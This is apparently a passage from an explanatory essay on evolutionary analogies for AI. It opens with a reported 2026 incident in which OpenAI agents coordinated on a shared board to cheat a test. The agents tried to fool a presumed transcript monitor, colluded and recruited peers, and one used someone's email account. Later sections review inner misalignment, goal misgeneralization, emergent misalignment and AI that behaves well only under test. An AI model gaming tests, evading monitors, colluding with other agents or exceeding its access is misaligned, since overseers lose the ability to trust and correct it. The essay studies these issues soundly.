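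Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's own attempt at the test. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to take part. One message gave permission to proceed only if the recipient accepted "permadeath". Another agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours, but gave in when reminded that the result could help hundreds of other agents. Several agents crashed their own runs this way while providing useful information.

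This looks a lot like Shulman's self-sacrifice, but the recruits often gave up little. Many had little budget left or had concluded they could no longer pass. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. If it runs the experiment, the group loses 0.02 expected passes and gains one. Even a slight tendency to help would favour running it.

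One agent proposed a small program that would report to the board on the scoring process after an agent's run had ended. Others tried the idea, but the agent that proposed it removed its own copy minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too great.

Selection also didn't favour sacrifice during those days, because agents that took risks didn't leave more copies than agents that held back. The tendency to help must have come from somewhere else. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't distinguish between these explanations.

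### Was the board stigmergy?

The way agents found the board resembles stigmergy, in which traces left in a shared environment coordinate work. Some agents first realised others existed when they saw what those others had fetched from the store. An agent could also continue work begun by another that had stopped running, as ants can continue a half-built nest.

Conventions spread through traces too. When the list of messages became too long to use easily, one agent made an inbox folder for itself and asked others to put their replies there. Hours later, another agent looked at a different agent's inbox and copied the arrangement without being ordered to.

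But stigmergy excludes direct messages and orders, and the board contained many of both. Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 readable messages and tagged 24,778 as targeted. A message that assigns a job to a named agent is an ordinary order, even if it sits in a shared folder until the recipient finds it. So the board was partly stigmergic, but its larger projects depended heavily on a kind of management that ants don't have.

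The programmer Simon Willison describes what may be a clearer case from June 2026, in which agents left messages for each other on a wiki. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they started making backup copies with names that began with ZZZ. The pattern of missing pages was a trace that changed their behavior, although the agents also posted a written warning.

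The board had no equivalent of evaporation, which stops ant algorithms from getting stuck on old solutions. This mattered because the group's main project rested on a mistake. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a second AI model would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached improperly. Hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool this check. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers.

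The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report back that the answer had passed. On the double bridge, most ants end up using the short branch because ants return from it sooner. Here, the agents that took the simplest path sent back almost no information.

### A swarm or a badly run test

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the more alarmed commentators on the incident. In *Import AI 471* (2026), he described a culture of emergent cooperation that let the agents act as a swarm and even sacrifice themselves. He worries that AI systems are both faster than humans and better at coordinating. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators also called the incident a major warning shot.

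The investigation found that the agents had commanders, but their hierarchy wasn't an Overmind, because several coordinators worked at once and agents could refuse, delay or ignore an assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described "a sprawling hierarchy", which was closer to the findings than an earlier comparison with ants. In *AI*, a Substack post from before the investigation came out, baronca had argued that the agents needed no commander, since a shared board could turn each local discovery into a common resource, much as an ant colony solves problems that no ant understands.

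Sceptics focus more on how OpenAI set up the test. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that popular accounts make the agents sound too human, and would prefer something closer to an accident report. According to an AI-assisted post by the writer Venkatesh Rao, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf points out that OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated system and did not monitor them adequately. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that he was "not so surprised". His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to work together through a shared message board.

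The investigators had AI systems label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason. The AI systems labelled 97 as wanting the scoring program or information about it, and 21 as mentioning helping peers, empowering the group or returning favours. Most agents had something to gain for their own task, so their participation alone doesn't demonstrate loyalty to a collective. The experiments that put an agent's own score at risk are better evidence of such loyalty.

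All of these figures need some caution. The records were so long that the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, read most of them. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

Rao's middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. He thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a new ultimate goal. Ordinary security failures explain how the agents could meet, but don't rule out that they organised themselves, just as pheromone chemistry, in Rao's words, does not make an ant trail "merely a chemical spill". A different population of agents might have met on the same board and done nothing together.

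### Evans and Holme on collective intelligence

A few months before the incident, three Google researchers argued that more powerful AI will come from groups like this, rather than from a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say they think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as larger primate groups, language and writing. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Similarly, they expect agents to split into copies, give the copies different subtasks and then combine the results.

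Their main experimental evidence concerns single models. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate among several viewpoints, and that this explains part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Researchers tested this by encouraging the models to produce more such conversation. The result suggests that disagreement helps with reasoning, but it doesn't show that many agents are better than one, since each debate came from a single model.

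The network scientist Petter Holme, who calls Evans and his colleagues his greatest role models at the moment, replied in March with *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects that groups also have mechanisms that make them stupid, and takes science's diminishing returns on investment as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the size of the group. He suggests that these mechanisms may now balance the ones that make groups smarter, so that agents that learned from human knowledge may reach the same limit. He doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He would prefer to stop arguing from analogies with human society altogether, his own included, because commercial pressure may soon make AI unlike the people it learned from.

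The July incident provides some evidence for both sides. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In one project, about a dozen agents helped a recruit prepare an experiment, which revealed the start of the command that ran the scoring program. But the project existed because the whole group had accepted the same false theory about the scoring, and working together apparently made the agents no better at noticing that the work was unnecessary.

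The incident is also a difficult case for the remedy Evans and colleagues propose. They argue that correcting models one at a time won't work for billions of agents, which will need institutions with defined roles that stay the same whoever fills them, like the judge and jury in a court. The board had roles, permissions and vetoes within days, and eventually digital signatures to stop impersonation, but these institutions mostly helped the agents cheat more effectively.

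The agents did occasionally restrain one another. One agent that had gained access to someone's email account asked the board whether it should write to a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. But the investigators found few such cases, and no agent tried to alert a human. Evans and colleagues want humans to hold some of the roles and AI systems with different values to check each other. Nearly all the agents on the board, including those that could have objected, were copies of the same model.

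## Human evolution as a model of AI training, and its limits (2007–2026)

Training may have made the OpenAI agents ready to help each other. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on some measure, but predicting what the model will try to do in other circumstances is much harder. One common argument uses human evolution as a guide and has five steps.

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors whose behaviour led to more copies of their genes.
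2. It didn't give them the aim of spreading their genes. It gave them other wants, such as sweet food and sex, which usually led to reproduction in the conditions of the time.
3. Conditions changed, and people went on pursuing those wants even where they no longer led to reproduction. They invented ice cream and contraception.
4. Training an AI system is similar, because it keeps whatever does well on a chosen measure.
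5. So a system that people train for one goal may come to want something else, and nobody may notice until its circumstances change.

The usual measure of success in step 1 is inclusive genetic fitness. It counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps its relatives have, weighted by relatedness.

The word "may" in step 5 is important because some writers use human evolution only to show that training can produce the wrong goals, while others think it shows that training will do so by default.

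### From taste buds to learned optimizers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) covers the human half of the argument and doesn't mention AI. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more children. Our taste buds haven't changed since, but a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could have found.

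A taste bud makes its owner want more of the same food, whether the next meal helps or harms, and it contains no record of why it spread. Yudkowsky compares it to a screwdriver, which won't reshape itself to fit a different screw because its purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the tool. He adds that nobody who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That goes too far, since such a person might eat one to please a possible partner, but few people choose food with the aim of spreading their genes.

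In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to machine learning. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that give a low error. The model it produces may or may not be one. It would be if, for example, it predicted the results of several plans and picked the best.

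In their terms, the training process is the base optimizer and a network of this kind is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), or more plainly a "learned optimizer". Programmers choose only the base objective, the measure that training improves. The learned optimizer's own objective is whatever led to good results in training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would behave identically in training and get the same reward, so the programmers couldn't tell from the results which one they had. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the agent that seeks red things would go to the box instead of the door. This differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent is still good at navigating mazes.

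They divide alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a measure that matches the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment means getting the learned objective to match that measure. Sims's creatures that scored well by falling over were a failure of outer alignment, because his score rewarded falling. The red-seeker is a failure of inner alignment, because it learned the wrong objective even though the programmers rewarded the right thing.

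Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as their example from outside computing. Plants carry out habits that selection favoured, whereas people search for ways to get what they want, so they can do things that selection never tested, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. A footnote warns that they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They use it to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to show that a mismatch between what selection favours and what people want can exist.

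### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares drew a much stronger conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicts the system's good behaviour will fail at the same time, and calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

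Yudkowsky gave one reason why abilities would carry over to new situations when goals don't, in a 2022 list of dangers that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He argued that the world corrects false beliefs. If a system is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridges will collapse, whatever it wants them for. But nothing similar corrects a wrong goal as long as the goal leads to the right behaviour in training.

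Soares adds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and that these lessons are equally useful for almost any goal. He also thinks greater ability would undo some of what developers had trained. For example, a system trained to accept shutdown may start to resist it once it becomes good at long-range planning and works out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals.

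In Soares's story about a fictional company, OpenMind, the company's systems at first follow instructions in video games, allow certain characters to remove them from play and answer moral questions correctly. Soares wouldn't count these results as evidence that the systems are safe. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

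This makes his theory hard to test before it is too late, which he admits is inconvenient. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing systems pass certain unspecified levels of ability without a sharp left turn.

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is sucralose. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented this artificial sweetener, which supplies almost none.

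### What selection and gradient descent have in common

To judge step 4, it helps to write selection and training in the same notation. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, does this with an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

change in average = Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ)

Here θ is an individual's value for some trait, and w is its relative fitness, scaled so that the average is 1. The covariance term measures how strongly higher trait values are associated with leaving more copies. The other term adds any change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

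Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 2 and a relative fitness of 0.8, and the other half has a trait value of 4 and a relative fitness of 1.2. In the next generation, 40% have a value of 2 and 60% have a value of 4, so selection raises the average from 3 to 3.2. If every individual also learns something that raises its value by 0.1 and passes this on, the average reaches 3.3.

Frank splits selection's contribution into two factors, the slope and the variance. The slope is how steeply fitness rises with the trait. In the example, fitness rises by 0.4 over two units of the trait, so the slope is 0.2. The variance, which is 1 here, determines how far a given slope moves the population. Multiplying them gives the 0.2 that selection contributed. With several traits, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, and the result has the same form as Lande's equation.

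Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by something, namely the step size, which in the simplest version is the same for every parameter. Frank connects the two cases by imagining a population whose members become more and more alike. In the limit only one set of values remains, and the slope across the population becomes an ordinary slope at a single point. His general law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

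where f is the slope (the "force"), M is the multiplier (the "metric"), b is bias and ξ is random noise. Bias includes momentum, which keeps parameters moving in the direction of earlier steps.

Plain gradient descent has no covariances between parameters, but it can still produce correlated responses in what a model does. Suppose the length of a model's answers, L, and the amount of explanation in them, E, depend on two parameters, a and b:

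L = a

E = 0.8a + 0.6b

Training favours shorter answers, with a slope of −0.5 on length, and is indifferent to explanation. With a step size of 1, a falls by 0.5 and b stays the same. Length therefore falls by 0.5 and explanation by 0.4, which are the same numbers as for the sheep's bodies and horns. (The example isn't Frank's.)

This works in any model if the steps are small. The link between two behaviours is each parameter's effect on one multiplied by its effect on the other, summed over all parameters. Here that is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The link in sheep depends on inherited variation across the flock, whereas in a model it depends on which parameters the two behaviours share, so no population of models is needed.

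So the two processes share a form, and both can change traits that nobody selected. But this only weakly supports the argument about goals. Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The law also covers Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, which nobody expects to develop unintended goals.

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that selection can strengthen the links between genes that have worked well together, much as a neural network learns associations. Later mutations may then tend to produce whole combinations that resemble past successes, which would let evolution generalise from experience. Their argument covers which organisms evolution can produce, but not what those organisms will want.

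The differences matter more for the argument about goals:

| | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | The parameters of one model |
| What drives the change | Differences in reproduction | A measure of error or reward that people choose |
| How precise the feedback is | How many offspring an individual leaves | A slope for every parameter |
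| What happens within one lifetime or run | Most of what a person knows and many of the things they want develop | The model can use new information, but its parameters usually stay fixed |

Natural selection can act on a child's harmful habit only through the number of descendants the child eventually leaves, whereas a developer who sees a model give a harmful answer can train against that answer the same day. Neither process can correct behaviour that hasn't yet appeared.

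### Who designs the learning

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that people won't build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution built the brain. AGI roughly means AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person. The analogy requires three conditions: an automatic search finds an algorithm, the search does most of the design and leaves people puzzled about how the result works, and the result is then intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes thinks any two of these might hold together but doubts that all three will.

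He prefers to compare the human genome with the code that programmers write, so programmers take the place of evolution. Learning during a person's life then corresponds to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model.

Engineers have usually designed things themselves instead of using evolutionary search. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't evolve their aircraft through thousands of generations. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks automatic search is best for algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run. Testing a million candidates one after another, at a week each, would take about 19,000 years.

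Language models only partly fit Byrnes's picture. People wrote the training code, but gradient descent found the methods trained models use to answer questions, and nobody fully understands those methods. Byrnes knew this about GPT-3 (2020), and granted that it learns in a limited sense as it processes a text, but he thought this kind of learning wouldn't be enough for human-level AI. Developers have since built much more capable language models using the same basic training plan, so the evolutionary analogy suits these systems better than it suits the brain-like systems he expected.

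He didn't mean the objection to reassure, since he saw serious inner alignment problems either way. In his 2025 review, Byrnes rebuilt the argument without evolution. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, a dislike of injury, a liking for sweet food and other sensible drives. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.

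Ev is a designer with foresight, so the usual objection that evolution is blind doesn't apply to her. Byrnes argues that even a designer who specifies every drive may not predict what a learner will want after it has transformed its surroundings. However, Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, which AI developers don't have to do.

### Why human progress was so fast

The case for a sharp left turn rests partly on how suddenly humans overtook other species. Soares notes that humans used machines to surpass every other animal in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity within a moment of evolutionary time.

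Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks a bottleneck explains this. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on almost nothing except their genes. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person per evolutionary step. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

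AI developers don't have this bottleneck to remove. To recreate it, they would have to start a learner, let it take a billion steps, delete everything it had learned, adjust its starting point slightly and begin again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into training one large model. Researchers have tried training at two levels, but in an example that Pope cites, the inner level used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the rest, and a later study got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner level.

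Pope concludes that nobody should refer to evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this a leap, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The objection seems right about illustrations, but Pope's explanation does remove much of the reason for expecting AI to repeat the speed of the human change. He still thinks fast progress is possible in other ways, such as AI systems speeding up AI research, and he expects experiments on current systems to be a better guide to those.

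Byrnes replies that Pope explains how people pass on ideas but neglects how they judge them and build on the good ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes expects a large change when AI systems can do this in every field. The July 2026 agents did only part of it, because they built on each other's ideas but did not notice that their theory of how the scoring worked was false.

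Pope also disputes what contraception and ice cream show about goals. Modern people grow up with modern food, and their brains learn from it from the start, so he sees ancestral and modern humans as the results of two training runs in different environments. The argument from these examples needs one trained system that behaves differently in new conditions.

This is a good objection, but it does not apply to every case. The women who first took the contraceptive pill in 1960 had grown up without it. The two "training runs" also share an inborn reward system, which led to useful eating habits in one environment and harmful ones in another. A developer who reuses a reward in a new setting could have the same problem.

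Soares's last point is that evolution set up the brain's rewards but had no mechanism for checking what each child learned from them. Developers can look at what a model has learned and train it again. He accepts that their foresight gives them a better chance than evolution had, though they may not use it.

Pope expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the advances to ruin any of the methods, but he didn't test the 88 pairs. The advances he lists, such as more efficient training, are also much smaller than the change Soares has in mind.

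### What evolution selected for

Kaj Sotala disputes step 1 in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait but isn't itself a trait that selection can favour, and that the traits that do well keep changing. For example, selection favours bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that make neither in others. By contrast, a program learning to play Go is rewarded for winning throughout training. Sotala therefore thinks AI systems should be more likely than humans to pursue the goal they were trained for.

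A commenter replies that the two descriptions are compatible. Selection favours long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, which is the same as always favouring "long fur if cold, otherwise short". Fitness is then a huge list of such rules. No animal could hold the whole list in mind, so animals evolved simpler wants that worked well enough. In the commenter's view, training an AI on human values would likewise produce whatever most simply fits the training examples. This answers Sotala's point about the target, but it also suggests that a simple target, such as winning at Go, may be easier to instil than human values.

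*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related objection that evolution isn't a person and has no goals to betray. But the essay accepts that one can restate the argument by treating evolution as a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces.

Sotala also thinks the argument exaggerates how much people have changed. We still want food, sex, status and children, and can follow the motives of characters in Homer. Another commenter distinguishes drives that specify exactly what to do, such as the one that makes us breathe, from those that leave the method to the individual, such as curiosity and the fear of death. The campaign to eradicate smallpox was new behaviour that came from ancient drives, and no one could plan it until people understood how the disease spread. An AI system with similarly abstract drives could start to behave very differently without any change in those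 drives.

Sotala answers that ancient people would have cheered the doctors. He concludes that new behaviour alone doesn't show that values have turned against their origins. He accepts a weak version of the argument, that new conditions may shift a system's behaviour by some unknown amount. He rejects the strong version, that the human record shows AI will by default depart disastrously from its training. His commenter thinks the argument needs only the weak version. But that version isn't enough to support Soares's claim that the failure is predictable.

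### What a single species can establish

Writers also disagree about whether humans are an example of failure. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points out that human intelligence enormously increased the number of humans. If intelligent species commonly destroyed their own fitness, he would expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities. Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, adds that humanity may spread to other galaxies, although she thinks there is a large chance that we wreck this future.

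The missing ruins are weak evidence, since there would also be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build cities. The success may not last. Most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman that keep a population steady. At 1.5 births, each generation is about 71% as large as the last, and after ten generations 3.5% of the original number remain. The decline probably wouldn't go that far, because if a strong wish for children is heritable, selection will favour it. Byrnes thinks the question of success has no answer. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on what we decide she had wanted.

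If we still count humans as a failure, that one case refutes the claim that selection for a result always produces a creature that wants that result, but it doesn't establish how often selection fails in this way. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would, after one failure in one trial, estimate the rate at 67%, with a 90% range from 22% to 97%. Even this estimate assumes that human evolution is a fair sample of training processes, which is the point in dispute.

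Counting sugar, sex and status as separate cases adds little evidence, since they all come from the same process in the same species. Other animals also add little if Hubinger and colleagues are right that most organisms merely carry out inherited habits.

### Wrong goals in trained systems

Researchers can retrain a model with one condition changed, which they can't do with human evolution. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the red-door example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end.

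The agent still avoided the obstacles, so its skill carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal did not. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. That fits Pope's view that developers can correct what evolution couldn't, but they have to know which coincidence to remove from training. The experiment doesn't show that the agent was a learned optimizer, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

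*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reported a less predictable change in language models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some gave harmful advice, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

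No example in the training data praised enslaving anyone, so this looks like a correlated response. The 20% figure applies to questions the researchers picked out, so it doesn't measure how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. They also chose the flawed code deliberately, whereas the CoinRun agent went wrong even though its reward was correct.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This model gave almost no misaligned answers. The misalignment therefore depended on the model giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it, not on the code alone.

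## Whether competition selects for selfish AI (2004–2026)

Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by choosing its training examples, and a careful developer can choose better ones. But companies and customers also choose between finished models, so a model that behaves badly can still spread if it sells. Several writers have argued that this competition would gradually favour AI systems that succeed in ways that harm people.

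### Bostrom's warning

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) explored futures in which unregulated evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He thereby separated complexity from value, though people sometimes think evolution steadily increases both.

One kind of digital mind can come to vastly outnumber another without attacking it. Suppose two kinds earn money and spend it on making more minds like themselves. One works all the time and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its time on music and friendship, and grows by 9%. If the two start in equal numbers, the second makes up only about 1% of the population after 500 years, although its numbers have grown enormously. If growth later stops because computers run out, and the minds have to compete for existing computers,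 that 1% may disappear too.

Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what makes future minds successful. In the example, a tax on minds that never rest could reduce their growth to 9% as well. The policy would have to be global because a country that refused to impose the tax would soon contain most of the minds. Six years later, Shulman described a market for emulations that has the same problem.

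### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right about both, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

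He starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary, partly because different users give them different goals and limits. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its own not to get caught. New systems also resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions and, even when they train a model from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. Finally, people adopt some systems more than others.

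Hendrycks says web browsers already evolve this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so part of Chrome's design has spread into a rival's product.

AI development probably meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does the development of web browsers, which people don't generally see as a threat. The conditions don't determine which traits will spread or how fast. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, but he expects it to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete fiercely.

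He argues that competition leaves people little choice about which AI systems to copy, so the fact that people make the decision doesn't rule out natural selection. For example, leaders at war may well let AI run their weapons, despite a 10% chance of losing control of them, if they expect certain defeat otherwise. He therefore rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection, and thinks nearly all commercial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

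He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and even their makers don't fully understand how they work. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but that doesn't mean the newer systems were more selfish.

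### Why selection might favour selfishness

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an organism or an AI system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. It need not involve selfish intention. A male lion often kills cubs fathered by other males, because their mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would become less common than one that made them kill their rivals' cubs, regardless of the lions' motives.

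He expects several harmful traits to help AI systems spread. A system that only appears useful can win customers who can't tell the difference. One that is hard to remove, perhaps because a company has built its operations around it, will outlast one that is easy to switch off. A system that breaks the law when nobody would notice has more options than one that always obeys. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* makes the same point about businesses, which can beat honest rivals by stealing trade secrets if the theft is lucrative and hard to detect.

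The last of these arguments, that having more options is an advantage, holds only when regulators are weak or the penalties are small. If cheating brings in $1 million and a company has a 5% chance of paying a $10 million fine, it gains $500,000 on average. At a 20% chance, it loses $1 million on average.

Hendrycks is more cautious in some places than in others. The paper's main claim is that evolutionary forces "could" give the most influential AI agents selfish tendencies, but Hendrycks concludes there that AIs will likely be selfish. In the course slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) states without qualification that future AI agents will have such tendencies.

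### Why cooperation might not protect humans

Natural selection also produces vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and ants that work for their colony. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and finds that they would mostly lead AI systems to help each other.

| Why helping can pay | Why he doubts that it would protect humans |
|---|---|
| The recipient returns the favour | Humans would have little to offer AI systems that were far more capable |
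| Helpers gain a good reputation, so others help them | AI systems could get more from cooperating with each other |
| The recipient is a relative | AI systems are far more closely related to each other than to us |
| Cooperative groups outcompete other groups | Groups of AI systems would do better without human members |
| Intelligent beings discover that helping is right | The true morality might not favour humans, and AI systems might not follow it |

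The third row is an application of Hamilton's rule. The fourth has a further drawback, because competition between groups tends to make their members hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

These are good reasons not to expect AI systems to evolve kindness to humans from nothing, but language models already learn from human writing, and companies then train them to be helpful. Selection would remove that helpfulness only if less helpful models were copied more. The situation in the first row is also distant. As long as people pay for the computers, they can offer something every AI system needs, and Hendrycks agrees that favours can work until that changes.

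### Hendrycks's countermeasures

His remedies start with what developers reward. He worries that a powerful AI system committed to one moral theory could do great harm by following it too far. He suggests a simulated parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarianism gets 40% of the delegates and two rival theories get 30% each, no theory has a majority, so the delegates have to bargain. For example, the utilitarians might want to replace humans with happier digital minds, but agree to leave humans alone if the others agree to make them happy.

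Rewards can't expose a system that behaves well only during tests. Hendrycks compares such a system to Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test. He therefore wants safeguards inside the system, such as a separate "artificial conscience" module that blocks immoral actions before the system takes them. Developers could also use other AI systems to search a model's inner workings for harmful plans.

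One of his remedies is for AI systems with different goals to band together against any system that tries to dominate the rest, an arrangement he calls a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, or if they all turned against humans. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and to cooperate closely enough to end the race between countries. He advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive.

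He doesn't think any of these measures is reliable alone. Many of them are forms of breeding, which his critics think people already do fairly well.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that these conditions are a minimum and that processes meeting them can produce very different results. They describe the differences using Godfrey-Smith's concept of Darwinian spaces.

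Each dimension of a Darwinian space measures one way in which a population can resemble or differ from a standard case of natural selection, such as a population of wild animals. The philosophers use some of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions and add two that matter more for technology, the last two in this table.

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately copying works | Very accurately, with rare mutations | Usually without error, so most changes come from people or training |
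| Whether special parts do the reproducing | Yes, eggs and sperm | No, a computer copies whole files |
| Whether small changes have small effects | Often | Often for a model's parameters, rarely for its code |
| Whether success depends on an individual's own traits | Mostly | Partly, since marketing and default settings also matter |
| Who passes on traits | Parents | Earlier versions and competitors' products |
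| Whether anyone plans the changes or chooses the winners | No | Engineers often do both |

(Boudry and Friederich don't place AI on every dimension, so some entries in the last column go beyond their paper.)

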